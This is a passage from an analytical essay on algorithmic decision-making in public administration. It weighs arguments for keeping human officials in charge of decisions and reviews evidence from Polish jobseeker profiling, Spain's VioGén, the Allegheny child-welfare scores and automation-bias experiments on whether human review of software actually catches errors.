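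On this view, some of what *Noise* condemns might be attention to the individual. In a passage quoted by Econlib, the book attributes most noise to how particular judges treat particular defendants rather than to some judges being stricter overall. Defenders can answer that noise studies give everyone the same case, so the differences must come from the judges. That is correct, but such studies also leave out anything an official might have learned by making a phone call.

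Research in Meehl's tradition comes closer to testing this. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) reports that formulas kept their advantage even when clinicians had additional information. The Minnesota notes likewise find that the amount of data clinicians had made no difference overall, although they had more data in the eight studies where they outperformed the formulas. An official who feels sure that a case is an exception is therefore often wrong, and an office that lets staff override the software freely may lose much of its benefit.

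*The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism* also cautions that this doesn't prove that doctors should follow uniform guidelines instead of their own judgement. Public decisions call for further caution because the studies concern predictions, while a public decision can depend on a fact about the present, such as whether a son is a guest. Somebody has to ask about that, because even a very good statistic about sons can't establish it.

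Huq would say that an office can use software to ask the questions, since nothing prevents it from giving a machine individual evidence. The housing form could include a question about temporary guests, which would solve this family's problem more cheaply than an official could. But the question wouldn't help the next family, whose circumstances the form's designers didn't think of, unless the office reads what people write in the margin.

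## The case for keeping a person as the decision-maker

An official who reads the margin of the form might learn that the son is only a guest. That is a practical reason to let her decide the claim, but it would disappear if software could find out such things equally well. Other defenders of human decision-making would still object to the software, because they think the state owes people a certain kind of procedure when it exercises power over them, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes.

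Writers often treat these two arguments as one, although different evidence is relevant to each. If a city found that its officials were less accurate than its software, that would weaken the practical argument there but not the procedural one. The practical argument supports augmentation, because it depends on what the official adds to the software's work, whereas the procedural argument can justify requiring an official even when she adds nothing to accuracy.

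### What an official can notice

Idaho used an algorithm to set care budgets for disabled adults, and many of them sued after their budgets suddenly fell. *From Rule of Law to Algorithmic Rule by Law* (Smuha, 2024) reports that the lawsuit revealed a formula that cut a person's budget by $8,095 for having "other neurological impairment(s)" and by $5,715 for needing a high level of help with feeding. This was probably because many needs occur together, which makes it hard for a statistical model to estimate the cost of each one.

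Smuha thinks a human assessor would have found it evident that people with more impairments need more money. The assessor would have caught the formula's error, but only if she could see how it used each answer. From the total alone, she couldn't tell that the question about feeding had lowered it. An office that wants its staff to catch such errors therefore has to show them more than the total.

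In 2006, Indiana set out to outsource and automate the eligibility checks for several welfare programmes, including food stamps. Smuha, drawing on Virginia Eubanks's account, describes how the new system treated any departure from the application process, even a missed phone call from a caseworker, as a refusal to cooperate, and denied the claim. Most caseworkers would have called again, but the system gave them little room to correct such errors.

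The tender for the Indiana system listed moving clients off the welfare rolls as one of its aims. An official can correct only the errors her employer lets her correct, and an authority that wants fewer claimants may not mind some wrongful refusals. The practical argument also rests on two assumptions that researchers can test: that officials with the necessary time and power will use them, and that they will improve more decisions than they make worse.

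### Danaher's threat of algocracy

*The Threat of Algocracy* (Danaher, 2016) presents the best-known version of the procedural argument. Danaher uses "algocracy" to mean a system of governance in which algorithms structure and limit what people can do. His concern is opacity, meaning that people can't understand the basis on which an authority decides about them. He treats secret data collection as a separate problem of privacy, and he isn't worried here about machines seizing power for themselves.

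Danaher argues that a coercive procedure needs legitimacy to have rightful authority over people, and that legitimacy depends on both the procedure itself and its results. Accuracy alone isn't enough, because a court could then mistreat witnesses whenever this produced more accurate verdicts. Results still matter, because otherwise a respectful process that reliably led to terrible decisions would be beyond criticism.

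His model is an argument by the philosopher David Estlund about rule by those who know best, or "epistocracy". Suppose that good outcomes make decisions legitimate and that some people are better at reaching them. It seems to follow that those people should rule. Estlund rejects the conclusion because a procedure also has to be justifiable to the people under it, in terms they can understand. Danaher applies the same reasoning to software:

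1. A procedure for making public decisions is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems reduces people's ability to do either.
3. Reliance on such systems therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

He illustrates the second premise with Amazon's warehouses, where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is free shelf space. Workers know why the company does this, but they can't find anything without the algorithm's directions. Staff in a benefit office would be in a similar position if they knew that their software looks for fraud but had no idea why it picked a particular family.

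Danaher argues that citizens need more than a general explanation, such as that tax software selects the people most likely to evade tax. To respect citizens as moral equals, the state must let them examine and criticise the factors behind the selection, though they needn't understand every detail. He sees three obstacles to building systems that would allow this. Companies and agencies keep their methods secret, machine learning produces rules that even programmers struggle to interpret, and each new program is added to a tangle of older ones.

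The second premise is true of many systems, but not all. A published rule that refuses housing benefit to households with incomes above €2,000 a month is easier to understand than an official's impression that a claimant is hiding something. Danaher's argument is therefore an objection to opacity more than to automation, and it applies equally to an official who follows a fraud score that nobody can explain to her.

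Danaher therefore doubts that human review would solve the problem. Reviewers can't assess a system that nobody can interpret. If only experts can interpret it, citizens and judges have to rely on them, and rule by experts (epistocracy) merely replaces rule by algorithms (algocracy). Danaher also considers giving every citizen a private AI assistant to explain official decisions. Language models have made this far more realistic than it was in 2016, but an assistant can't explain factors that the authority keeps secret. Danaher's own worry is that people would end up deferring to the assistant. In the mixed teams of people and computers that played the best chess at the time, top-ranked players could be a handicap because they second-guessed the computer too often.

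Danaher doesn't conclude that governments should give up these systems. Tax agencies are short of staff, and algorithms can find patterns in financial data that people miss. Algorithms may also have procedural benefits. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky has argued that automated profiling protects minorities from officials' unconscious bias, and that the majority may prefer human profilers because it expects them to be biased in its favour. Danaher doesn't endorse this argument, since programmers can build their own biases into software, but he thinks it should be considered.

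*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025), a more recent reply, argues that opacity makes government illegitimate only by leading to violations of the public's rights. It adds that algorithmic decision-makers don't seem to be bound by the relevant obligations, so the usual standards of legitimacy apply to them with less force. This point matters in a thought experiment where an algorithm governs alone, but a housing office that buys software still has duties to the claimant. For such an office, the reply is useful because it shifts attention from how the software works to what the claimant is owed, such as a reason and a hearing.

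### Reasons and hearings

When an office gives reasons for refusing a claim, the claimant can check the refusal and decide whether to appeal. Giving reasons also treats her as someone the state must justify itself to. An opaque model makes such reasons hard to give, since the explanation in the refusal letter may have little to do with how the model reached its result.

Officials aren't transparent either. Danaher concedes that human experts "may know more than they can tell". A caseworker might refuse a claim because the story didn't sound right, then look for a missing payslip to cite in the letter. She may not realise that she decided first and found the stated reason afterwards. If the objection to software is that its explanations don't match how it reaches decisions, the same objection applies to her.

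Defenders of human decision-making can answer that a legal reason is meant to justify a decision, not to describe what the official was thinking. If the law requires a payslip and the claimant hasn't sent one, the refusal is justified whatever first made the official suspicious. Giving the reason also commits the office to it. If the claimant then sends the payslip, the office must pay or find a better reason. This answer works well for most refusals, but not when a hidden motive makes the decision unlawful. For example, an official who asks only foreign claimants for payslips can give a valid reason for every refusal.

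Such discrimination is easier to detect in software than in an official. An auditor can run the same claim twice, changing only the claimant's nationality, and compare the results. This test doesn't work on an official who remembers the first file. The case for keeping her as the decision-maker therefore has to rest on the claimant being able to question and persuade her, rather than on her being easier to inspect.

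The value of a hearing depends on that too. Danaher discusses a proposal by Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, and the legal scholar Jason Schultz. They want people to know when an algorithm has targeted them, to see the evidence and logic used, and to be able to appeal to an impartial adjudicator. A form could collect the woman's statement that her son is a guest. But she might also argue that the household rule exists for people who share their money, and that her son contributes nothing. That argument is about what the rule means, and a form with boxes for names and incomes has no place for it.

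A language model could respond to a claimant's argument, perhaps more patiently than a tired official. The case for keeping a person must therefore rest on the view that the state should provide someone who has to face the claimant and take responsibility for the answer. Many people find this compelling. Others would prefer a quick and correct payment to a respectful conversation, and it is hard to say that they misunderstand their own interests.

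### Mercy

Mercy means treating someone more leniently than a rule demands because of her circumstances. Public officials can't show mercy whenever they like, but the law often leaves room for something close to it. Smuha (2026), in *AI, the Rule of Law, and Algorithmic Rule by Law*, argues that law needs open wording and discretion so that officials can apply general rules fairly to particular situations. Indiana could have programmed its system to forgive one missed call, but that kinder rule still wouldn't have helped someone who missed two because she was in hospital.

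But mercy may depend on who asks and how. A claimant who cries in the office may get it while one who writes a stiff letter doesn't, a kind of variation that Kahneman and his co-authors call noise. An office could make its staff record why they were lenient, so that the next claimant with the same reason, such as a hospital stay, gets the same treatment. Over time, this would turn many acts of mercy into rules, which software could then apply.

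Officials also don't always use the discretion they have. Under the law in the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, a parent owed the entire amount of any recovery. Smuha recounts that the tax authority interpreted this as "all or nothing". Parents had to repay the allowance for the whole year if they couldn't prove, say, the hours of care they had used, even if they had acted in good faith. People chose that interpretation, and Smuha says that the algorithmic system spread a policy that was already far too rigid. No algorithm was involved in an asylum case before the EU's Court of Justice. An authority had refused to protect someone from an armed conflict because of a single figure, the number of casualties relative to the area's population, without fully assessing the person's circumstances.

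These cases show that human decisions aren't always humane. Discretion still has value, since a later official or a judge can apply the same open-ended wording more generously, while a harsh rule fixed in code stays harsh until someone rewrites it.

### Law as a tool of those in power

Smuha's larger concern is how law changes when governments turn it into code. She contrasts the rule of law, which restrains those in power as well as everyone else, with rule by law, in which laws exist but no longer protect people and can become a means of oppression. When software helps bring about rule by law, she calls it "algorithmic rule by law."

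Automating a legal decision requires translating the law into code. A Belgian official who reads "exceptional circumstances" can respond to a situation that the legislator never imagined, but a developer who codes the phrase has to decide beforehand which circumstances count and which data prove them. Smuha says that this gives developers much of the power of interpretation, making the result less a "rule of code" than a "rule of coders". Unlike civil servants, developers have no professional duty to serve the public interest, and they make one central choice in place of many individual ones.

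She also warns of four related dangers. Efficiency tends to take priority over rights. Code turns law into legalism, the narrow application of rules without regard to their purpose. Opacity makes it harder for parliaments and courts to check the executive. The whole legal system becomes vulnerable, because someone can change a parameter in minutes without the public noticing.

A government can cause this harm through carelessness, as in the Dutch scandal, or on purpose. Smuha's examples of deliberate use include Hungary's plan to monitor Pride gatherings with facial recognition. She also warns that a well-meaning government may build infrastructure that a less well-meaning successor inherits.

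One reason to keep officials as decision-makers is that a government needs their cooperation. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) argues that a liberal state depends on officials who disagree and resist from within, and that the American founders relied on this friction to check concentrated power. A minister who wants to refuse most residence applications must persuade or replace many caseworkers, some of whom will object, delay or talk to journalists, whereas she may need only a few programmers if software makes the decisions.

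The argument that officials can obstruct a government that would use software abusively holds even if the software is more accurate in every ordinary case. But officials who can obstruct a cruel policy can also obstruct a fair one, and oppressive governments have rarely lacked willing staff. Officials make abuse slower and more visible, which is valuable, but they don't prevent it.

Smuha deliberately chose examples in which algorithms endangered the rule of law, so her cases show that the danger is real but not how common it is. She calls algorithmic rule by law a worst case and accepts that code can stop officials from acting corruptly.

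### Six threats to legitimacy

In *Legitimacy of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer (2022) try to organize these concerns using a familiar division of legitimacy into three parts. Input legitimacy depends on whether citizens' preferences shape what government does, throughput legitimacy on whether government follows proper procedures under effective checks, and output legitimacy on whether it produces results that citizens value. An earlier Dutch article by Meijer, Grimmelikhuijsen and Bovens (2021), *De legitimiteit van het algoritmisch bestuur*, describes two threats to each kind of legitimacy, with remedies.

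| Part of legitimacy | Threat | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Developers make political choices that elected representatives don't control | Expert support for parliament; firmer control over buying commercial systems |
| Input | Citizens have no direct say in systems that affect them | Citizens take part in design and monitoring |
| Throughput | The system breaches legal standards, including privacy | A legal test before use; an independent supervisor |
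| Throughput | Checks fail because the workings are hidden and responsibility is unclear | Transparency; clearly assigned responsibilities |
| Output | The system costs a lot and achieves little, or its effects change over time | Cost-benefit analysis; regular audits |
| Output | The system produces biased results or deprives people of human contact | Critics in the design team; a right to human contact and reconsideration |

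A system can do well on one of the three parts and fail on another. One that catches a lot of fraud, for example, may do well on output and still fail basic standards of fair procedure.

Only the last remedy requires a person to deal with individual cases. Having an official sign each housing refusal doesn't give parliament more control over the household rule or give tenants a say in it. Meijer and colleagues point out that Dutch planning law lets anyone comment on a proposed plan, whereas authorities often don't consider consulting citizens about an algorithm because they regard it as a technical matter. Consultation would meet part of Danaher's demand for participation, and it is possible whether or not software makes the final decision. But a say in the rule doesn't replace a hearing on how it applies to a person's own case.

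### What people accept

Survey experiments measure which arrangements people regard as legitimate. One online experiment with 572 participants compared three ways of deciding the European Union's budget: by EU politicians alone, by an algorithm alone, or by the two together. Participants rated the politicians alone as the most open to citizens' influence. They rated the joint arrangement about as highly as the politicians on the quality of the process and its results. They tended to regard the algorithm alone as illegitimate.

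This suggests that people will accept a lot of algorithmic help as long as politicians still have a part in the decision. But this budget sets priorities for a whole continent, and people may feel differently about software that adds up wages for a housing claim. The experiment also measured how people reacted to descriptions of these arrangements, not how they felt after living under them for years.

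Even a perfect survey couldn't show which arrangement is legitimate in Danaher's sense. People might see an algorithm as illegitimate even if it produces good results by a fair and open process, and they might accept one that doesn't. Meijer and Grimmelikhuijsen note in *Responsible and accountable algorithmization* that people may accept and obey an oppressive government because they fear the consequences of disobedience. They also mention SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud that had widespread support among government officials before a court found in early 2020 that it was discriminatory and insufficiently transparent.

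Some of the confusion comes from different uses of the word "legitimacy". Meijer and colleagues define it broadly as an internalised willingness to obey authority without coercion, which researchers can measure. Researchers can't measure legitimacy in Danaher's sense, which is a right to rule. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that critics of automated decisions have mostly invoked legitimacy without engaging with the political philosophy on it.

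Public acceptance still matters for practical reasons. People who trust an authority comply more readily, so the state needs less force. Public objections may also reveal something that a designer missed, such as how humiliating it is to plead one's case on a form. But most people will never apply for housing benefit, and their comfort with a system doesn't determine what the state owes the minority who do.

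### What a human decision may cost

If people are owed a human decision even when software is more accurate, some people will suffer from the extra errors. In the earlier example, officials wrongly refused 800 of 10,000 housing claims and software wrongly refused 500. Insisting on officials would mean 300 more wrongful refusals, and those families might reasonably ask why they should be wrongly refused for the sake of a principle. Danaher accepts that there is a trade-off and says only that we should be sure we can live with it.

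The city could reduce the cost of human review by letting software grant the clear claims and leaving every possible refusal to an official, as ETIAS does with travellers. Few people demand a hearing before the state pays them, and a person would still decide the cases where the state could do the most harm. If software granted sixty of the official's ninety claims a day, she would have fifteen minutes instead of five for each of the others, and could phone the woman about her son.

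## Whether officials with algorithmic advice still decide

An official who has fifteen minutes for a claim, enough time to make a phone call, may still approve whatever the software recommends. Whether she decides the claim depends on what she would do if the recommendation were wrong. Suppose the software recommends refusing a family that qualifies, and a careful look at the file would reveal the mistake. If she would notice it and pay the family, she is deciding claims, even in a year when every recommendation happens to be right. If she would approve the refusal anyway, the software decides the claim, even though she signs it.

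The legal test of meaningful human involvement is meant to check much the same thing. But an office rarely knows which recommendations were wrong, so most published figures report how often officials override the system, which is easier to count.

### Poland's jobseekers

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could apply for. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article by the researcher Jędrzej Niklas, reports that software calculated the profile from 24 pieces of data. Eight, such as age, gender, disability and length of unemployment, came from registration. The rest came from an interview in which a clerk matched the person's answers to options on a screen. The question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 options. According to GISWatch, an annual report on digital rights, each entry added between 0 and 8 points.

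The first profile was for people likely to find work quickly, at most 5% of the unemployed. About two thirds were in the second, which received most of the resources. The remaining third or so faced serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction, and in practice job centres offered them little. Someone given the wrong profile could therefore miss out on a training course.

The government originally meant the software to advise, and clerks could refuse its result. Early statistics suggest they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. Niklas reports that most clerks lacked the time to consider the result in detail, and that they feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned the decision. HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, adds that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category.

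Even a little extra work can discourage officials from overriding recommendations. If the official with ninety housing claims a day had to spend fifteen extra minutes on a phone call and a written justification for each override, every override would use up the time for three other claims. Overriding 5% of the recommendations would take more than an hour a day.

The Polish figure of 1% counts only cases in which staff openly disagreed with the software's result, so it doesn't prove that the software decided the rest. According to Niklas, the software did decide in many job centres, but in others the profile was only one part of a broader assessment, and staff sometimes adjusted decisions to what the jobseeker expected. Such adjustments needn't appear as overrides. A clerk who thought a man belonged in the second profile could have picked a different obstacle from the list of 22 so that the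 software calculated the profile she wanted.

Clerks also had plenty of reasons to disagree with the system. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that it was ineffective and potentially discriminatory, and that single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up in the third profile. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work. Doubting a tool is evidently not enough to make people override it when approving its output is quick and safe.

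Clerks couldn't have corrected some of the problems case by case. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) traced discrepancies between the law and the profiling algorithm to decisions people made behind the scenes while developing the algorithm. The government agreed to abolish the system by December 2019, after the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have specified which data the system used.

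### Spain's risk levels

Spanish police have used a system called VioGén since 2007 to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. After a woman reports violence, an officer fills in a questionnaire and the software calculates a risk level. The Spanish foundation Eticas reported in a 2022 external audit that officers kept the software's risk level in 95% of cases.

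Officers could raise the level if they saw a danger that the questionnaire had missed, but they couldn't lower it. This is a sensible precaution, since a woman can be killed if her level is too low. But it means that any officer who thought a level was too high is counted as agreeing in the 95% figure. Raising a level also committed the police to more protection and an earlier reassessment, which was a heavy burden for an understaffed station.

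Spanish officers overrode the algorithm at about five times the Polish rate, but this doesn't show that they were five times as independent. They could depart from its output in only one direction, and nobody knows how many wrong outputs either group saw.

### Fifty overrides in a thousand cases

Suppose software recommends granting or refusing 1,000 housing claims and is wrong about 100 of them. An official overrides 50 recommendations. Thirty of these were wrong, so she corrects them. The other 20 were right, so she creates 20 new errors:

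**errors that remain = 100 − 30 + 20 = 90**

Her review removes only a tenth of the errors. Other officials could override exactly as often, with very different results.

| How the official overrides | Overrides | Errors corrected | Errors created | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only wrong recommendations | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| As in the example | 50 | 30 | 20 | 90 |
| At random, on average | 50 | 5 | 45 | 140 |
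| Only correct recommendations | 50 | 0 | 50 | 150 |

All four have an override rate of 5%. The official in the example is clearly reading the files, because 60% of the recommendations she overrides are wrong, compared with the 10% expected if she chose at random. But she still accepts 70 of the 100 wrong recommendations, so most people whom the software treats wrongly don't benefit from her judgement.

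When a decision has only two possible outcomes, overrides reduce errors only if more than half of them are right. A very low override rate can be appropriate. If the software were wrong about only five claims in 1,000, a perfect reviewer would override five, half of Poland's rate. An auditor therefore needs to know how often the system is wrong before concluding from a low rate that the reviewers are careless.

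The number of remaining errors does not show what kind they are or whom they affect. If the 30 corrections saved families from wrongful refusals and the 20 new errors were wrongful payments, the review did more for claimants than a net gain of ten suggests. The official may also have helped some groups more than others, for example by correcting the refusals of 28 claimants with Dutch names and two with Moroccan names.

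### Advice that fits a stereotype

The public administration scholars Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands to test for automation bias and for what they call selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype.

In a first experiment, 605 participants made a decision about teachers after seeing a prediction of the teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some participants learned that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. The researchers found no evidence that participants followed the algorithm more often than the expert, which would have suggested that people defer to machines in particular.

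The second experiment, with 904 participants, repeated the comparison and also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when it concerned a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert again made no significant difference.

For their third experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc recruited 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, which they suggest had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, that alertness might fade as the scandal is forgotten. The participants may also have guessed what a study about ethnicity and algorithms was testing.

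The findings on automation bias show that participants deferred to an algorithm no more than to an expert. This is limited reassurance, because people can defer too much to both. A housing official who approves every wrong refusal an algorithm recommends still fails the claimants, even if she would have approved the same refusals on a senior colleague's recommendation.

*‘Just like I thought’*, an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system, suggests that people also follow advice because it matches their own intuition. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that did so, and explaining the recommendations had no effect on their trust. Such officers may reject bad advice instead of obeying it blindly, but they may also reject good advice that contradicts a prejudice. The finding also makes agreement hard to interpret, because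 an officer who would have sent the patrol to the same street anyway hasn't handed the decision to the software.

Susceptibility to automation bias seems to vary between groups. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found less of it in a sample from the US Military Academy than in the general public, and recommends training in decision-making generally and in AI. Training is a plausible explanation for the difference, although people at a military academy differ from the public in many other ways. The study also warns that reducing automation bias doesn't automatically reduce algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject advice after seeing that an algorithm can be wrong. An office that teaches staff to doubt the software should therefore also check how often they reject correct recommendations.

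### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

All of these experiments used invented cases. A software fault in Pennsylvania let researchers observe officials handling real cases with wrong scores. In Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, call workers at a child-welfare hotline decide whether to "screen in" a report of abuse or neglect, that is, send someone to investigate it. Since August 2016, a model has given them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child will later be taken from home or reported again. If the predicted risk of removal was high enough, the software marked the investigation as mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decide against it.

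After the launch, the county discovered that the live system had been miscalculating some of the model's inputs, partly because database queries wrongly returned zeros. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores workers should have seen and compared them with the scores shown. It excluded cases in which the law required an investigation or one was already open, which left 11,802 referrals.

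The tool clearly influenced the workers. Before it arrived, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified as mandatory, and afterwards they investigated 71% of such cases. The overall share of investigations stayed at about 45%, so the workers mainly changed which families they investigated.

Workers didn't follow the scores blindly. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the others. They were about equally likely to investigate cases that should have been mandatory whatever the displayed score, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

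Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases marked as mandatory and 57% of those marked by mistake. Outside the highest scores, overestimates made little visible difference to their choices. Needing a supervisor's approval may have discouraged some overrides, and a worker who fears missing an abused child has reason to accept a high score. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research that found a different pattern among Maryland judges who received miscalculated sentencing recommendations. For violent offences, the judges tended to accept recommendations that were mistakenly low and discount those that were mistakenly high.

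The workers probably succeeded partly because they could still open the records from which the software had drawn the wrong zeros, and because they had the caller's account. Many had made these decisions before the tool existed and knew how to read the raw data. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would do as well. The housing official in the earlier example would be less able to catch such an error if her screen showed only "income €2,900" and a recommendation to refuse.

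The correct score in this study is the one the model would have produced with the right inputs, but the model itself can be wrong about a child. If it overrates the risk in poor families because public agencies hold more data on them, the recalculated score does too. The workers therefore showed that they could compensate for a technical fault, which is easier than finding a flaw in the model. Some independent evidence suggests that the workers chose well. Among investigated cases with displayed scores from 11 to 15, social workers provided services in more than half of those that the software had underestimated and in 15% of the others.

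De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that workers' willingness to follow the tool had worsened racial disparities. They contrast this with Kentucky, where judges overrode recommendations based on low or moderate risk more often for black defendants than for white ones. The Kentucky pattern looks much like selective adherence outside the laboratory.

### What "decision support" means in a register

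Few authorities publish enough data for anyone to repeat the Allegheny study, but outsiders can often consult an algorithm register, a public list in which an authority describes the systems it uses. In these registers, authorities usually emphasise that people make the final decisions.

de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, studied one entry in the register of a Dutch city, to which they gave a fictitious name. It describes Avola, a rule-based system that helps caseworkers assess whether people are eligible for welfare benefits. According to the entry, caseworkers have the final say, and the city has assessed the system's impact on fundamental rights. The entry doesn't include the results of that assessment.

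The city let the researchers read the assessment. In response to a question about which measures of error the city used, someone had written that "it happens, but it is so marginal" that nobody could quantify it. Without an error rate, the city can't tell whether caseworkers agree with Avola because it is right or because they have stopped checking. Caseworkers may be especially inclined to trust software that simply applies the law, but coded rules will give the wrong answer if someone's registered address is out of date.

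One participant, from a civil society organisation, noted that the register couldn't show the conditions under which caseworkers decide. Caseworkers might be short of time, or reluctant to justify a departure from Avola to the staff who check such departures. Niklas described the same pressures in Poland, but this study's accounts of how the review could fail are hypothetical, and none of its eight participants was a caseworker. The study shows that the city hasn't backed up the description "decision support", though the description may still be accurate.

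Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems in it and found that the government had designed about 86% for its own employees. Many of these only translate, transcribe or search documents, so not all of them count as decision support.

When a system does affect decisions about people, officials keep the authority to decide, according to the entries. For example, one tool flags concerns for security screening, and officers make the final decision. Another, the border agency's Fuzzy Search, uses 28 banks of personal data to rank matches and flag high-risk travellers and goods. Das and colleagues found almost nothing in its entry about how officers review the flags, so a reader can't tell whether officers may ignore a flag or must stop the person. Few entries specify how the government trains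 staff to interpret a system's output.

Das and colleagues studied only what departments wrote, so they can't rule out that border officers examine every flag carefully. The register may also omit some systems. Chinook, which the immigration department uses to process visa and permit applications, doesn't appear in it under that name.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, an American scholar of algorithms in government, thinks this kind of reassurance does harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms. Some restrict decisions made by software alone, some require that officials be able to override the output, and others require human involvement to be meaningful.

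He argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect. They struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong, and many of their overrides make decisions worse. Yet the policies let an agency concede to critics that its risk score is inaccurate or biased and still adopt it, because an official will supposedly catch the mistakes. Oversight rules therefore make flawed systems look acceptable and shift responsibility onto frontline staff.

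Green would replace this with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all. If it proposed human review as a safeguard, it would need evidence that the review works. The public or its representatives would then examine the justification and approve or reject the system before the agency could use it. Under this rule, the Polish ministry would have had to test whether clerks could recognise a wrong profile, and the test might have shown that they had no time to check.

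The Allegheny study is evidence against Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms. Experienced workers with access to the records caught many wrong scores, so the claim is too strong as a general statement. Green could accept this and reply that agencies should produce such evidence before promising that their staff will catch errors. That would preserve his remedy, but his criticism of oversight would then depend on how each office organises it.

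The Allegheny case also shows a limit of approving a system in advance. The fault occurred when the system calculated its inputs live, so a committee that studied the model's past accuracy could easily have missed it. The call workers reduced the damage before anyone knew what was wrong. An agency therefore needs both a good reason for adopting the system and people who can react to new faults.

Politicians' approval can also become a formality. In the Dutch city, aldermen rely on risk assessments when deciding whether to approve a system, according to de Troya and colleagues. An alderman who approves Avola based on an assessment without error rates is in much the same position as a caseworker who approves its recommendations without reading them. Green's insistence on evidence is meant to prevent this, but it works only if someone turns down agencies that don't provide any.

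A more practical objection is that small councils can't run an experiment before buying every tool. They could share the results of tests on common products, although a review process that works in a well-staffed office may fail in a busy one. Critics of Green can also point out that officials make mistakes without algorithms, and that delaying a tool prolongs those mistakes. This objection is strongest where unaided decisions are poor, but it hardly excuses an office that has used a system for years without checking whether its reviewers notice errors.

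### Records that would settle the matter

An office could test whether its officials still decide by having other officials redo a random sample of past cases. These officials would not see the software's recommendation and would have enough time to phone the claimant. Since two officials can reasonably disagree, the office might count a recommendation as wrong only if two of them independently reach a different decision.

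If the software errs in a tenth of cases, a sample of 300 would contain about 30 wrong recommendations. If the original official had stopped nine of these, her success rate would be 30%, although with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 48%. That range is too wide to rank officials against each other, but it is enough to distinguish a review that catches some errors from one that catches none.

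The sample must include advice that officials approved as well as advice they overrode, because the errors they missed are among the approvals. The office should also separate wrongful refusals from wrongful payments, and compare groups of claimants. Otherwise a good average could hide the fact that an official corrects mistakes for only some people.

To learn how much the software influences its officials, the office could ask them to record a provisional decision in some cases before they see the recommendation. It could then distinguish an official who planned to grant a claim but changed her mind after seeing "refuse" from one who had intended to refuse anyway. Recording a first view takes time and may itself make officials more careful, so this is better suited to a sample than to every claim.

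The office could also measure directly whether officials notice errors by planting a few wrong recommendations and stopping the resulting letters before they go out. This only tests for the kinds of error it plants. If they are all obvious, such as an income with an extra zero, the office will learn little about whether officials would question something subtler, such as an adult son who has just registered at his mother's address.

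An office that overwrites its data can't check whether its officials still make the decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues could do their study because they had both the scores that workers saw and the inputs needed to recalculate them. An office should keep the recommendation as the official saw it, the software version and data that produced it, and the final decision. It should also record how long overrides take and how supervisors respond to them, because a count of errors wouldn't reveal a fear of repercussions like the Polish clerks'.

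Even excellent figures for a whole office don't prove that an official considered a particular claim. A court needs the record of the individual file for that. The time the file was open is weak evidence, because an official can leave a file open without reading it. A note that she rang the woman, asked how long the son was staying and weighed the answer against the household rule would be much stronger evidence.

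## Whether algorithmic advice improves decisions

An official who phones the claimant and weighs the answer has decided the claim, but may have decided it badly. Software can improve her decisions without augmenting them in the strict sense, because she may decide better with its advice than without it but still worse than the software alone.

Most of the good evidence comes from bail courts. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal justice, separates three questions: how well a score predicts behaviour, whether it predicts better than a judge, and whether it changes what judges decide. A score can predict behaviour well, and better than a judge, without improving decisions, because judges may ignore it or follow it in the wrong cases.

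### The people a court never released

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether to release the person before trial and on what conditions. A pretrial risk score estimates how likely the person is, if released, to miss a court date or commit a crime while awaiting trial, not whether they are guilty.

One widely studied example is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which was developed with funding from the philanthropic foundation Arnold Ventures. It uses the defendant's age, current charge and criminal history, but not race or gender. It scores the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and adds a warning flag for violent crime. A second formula combines the scores and flag with local policies and resources to recommend conditions of release.

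Checking such a score is difficult because courts see only some of the outcomes. Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 people and detains 30. The records will show how many of the 70 committed a crime, but not what the other 30 would have done. If following the score would have meant releasing ten of those 30, researchers can't tell how many of the ten would have committed a crime. They also can't assume that the ten resemble released people with the same score, because the judge may have detained them for something that isn't in the data, such as a threat in the courtroom. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

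### A simulation in New York

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) addresses the problem partly by using the more or less random assignment of cases to judges in New York City, which means that strict and lenient judges see similar defendants.

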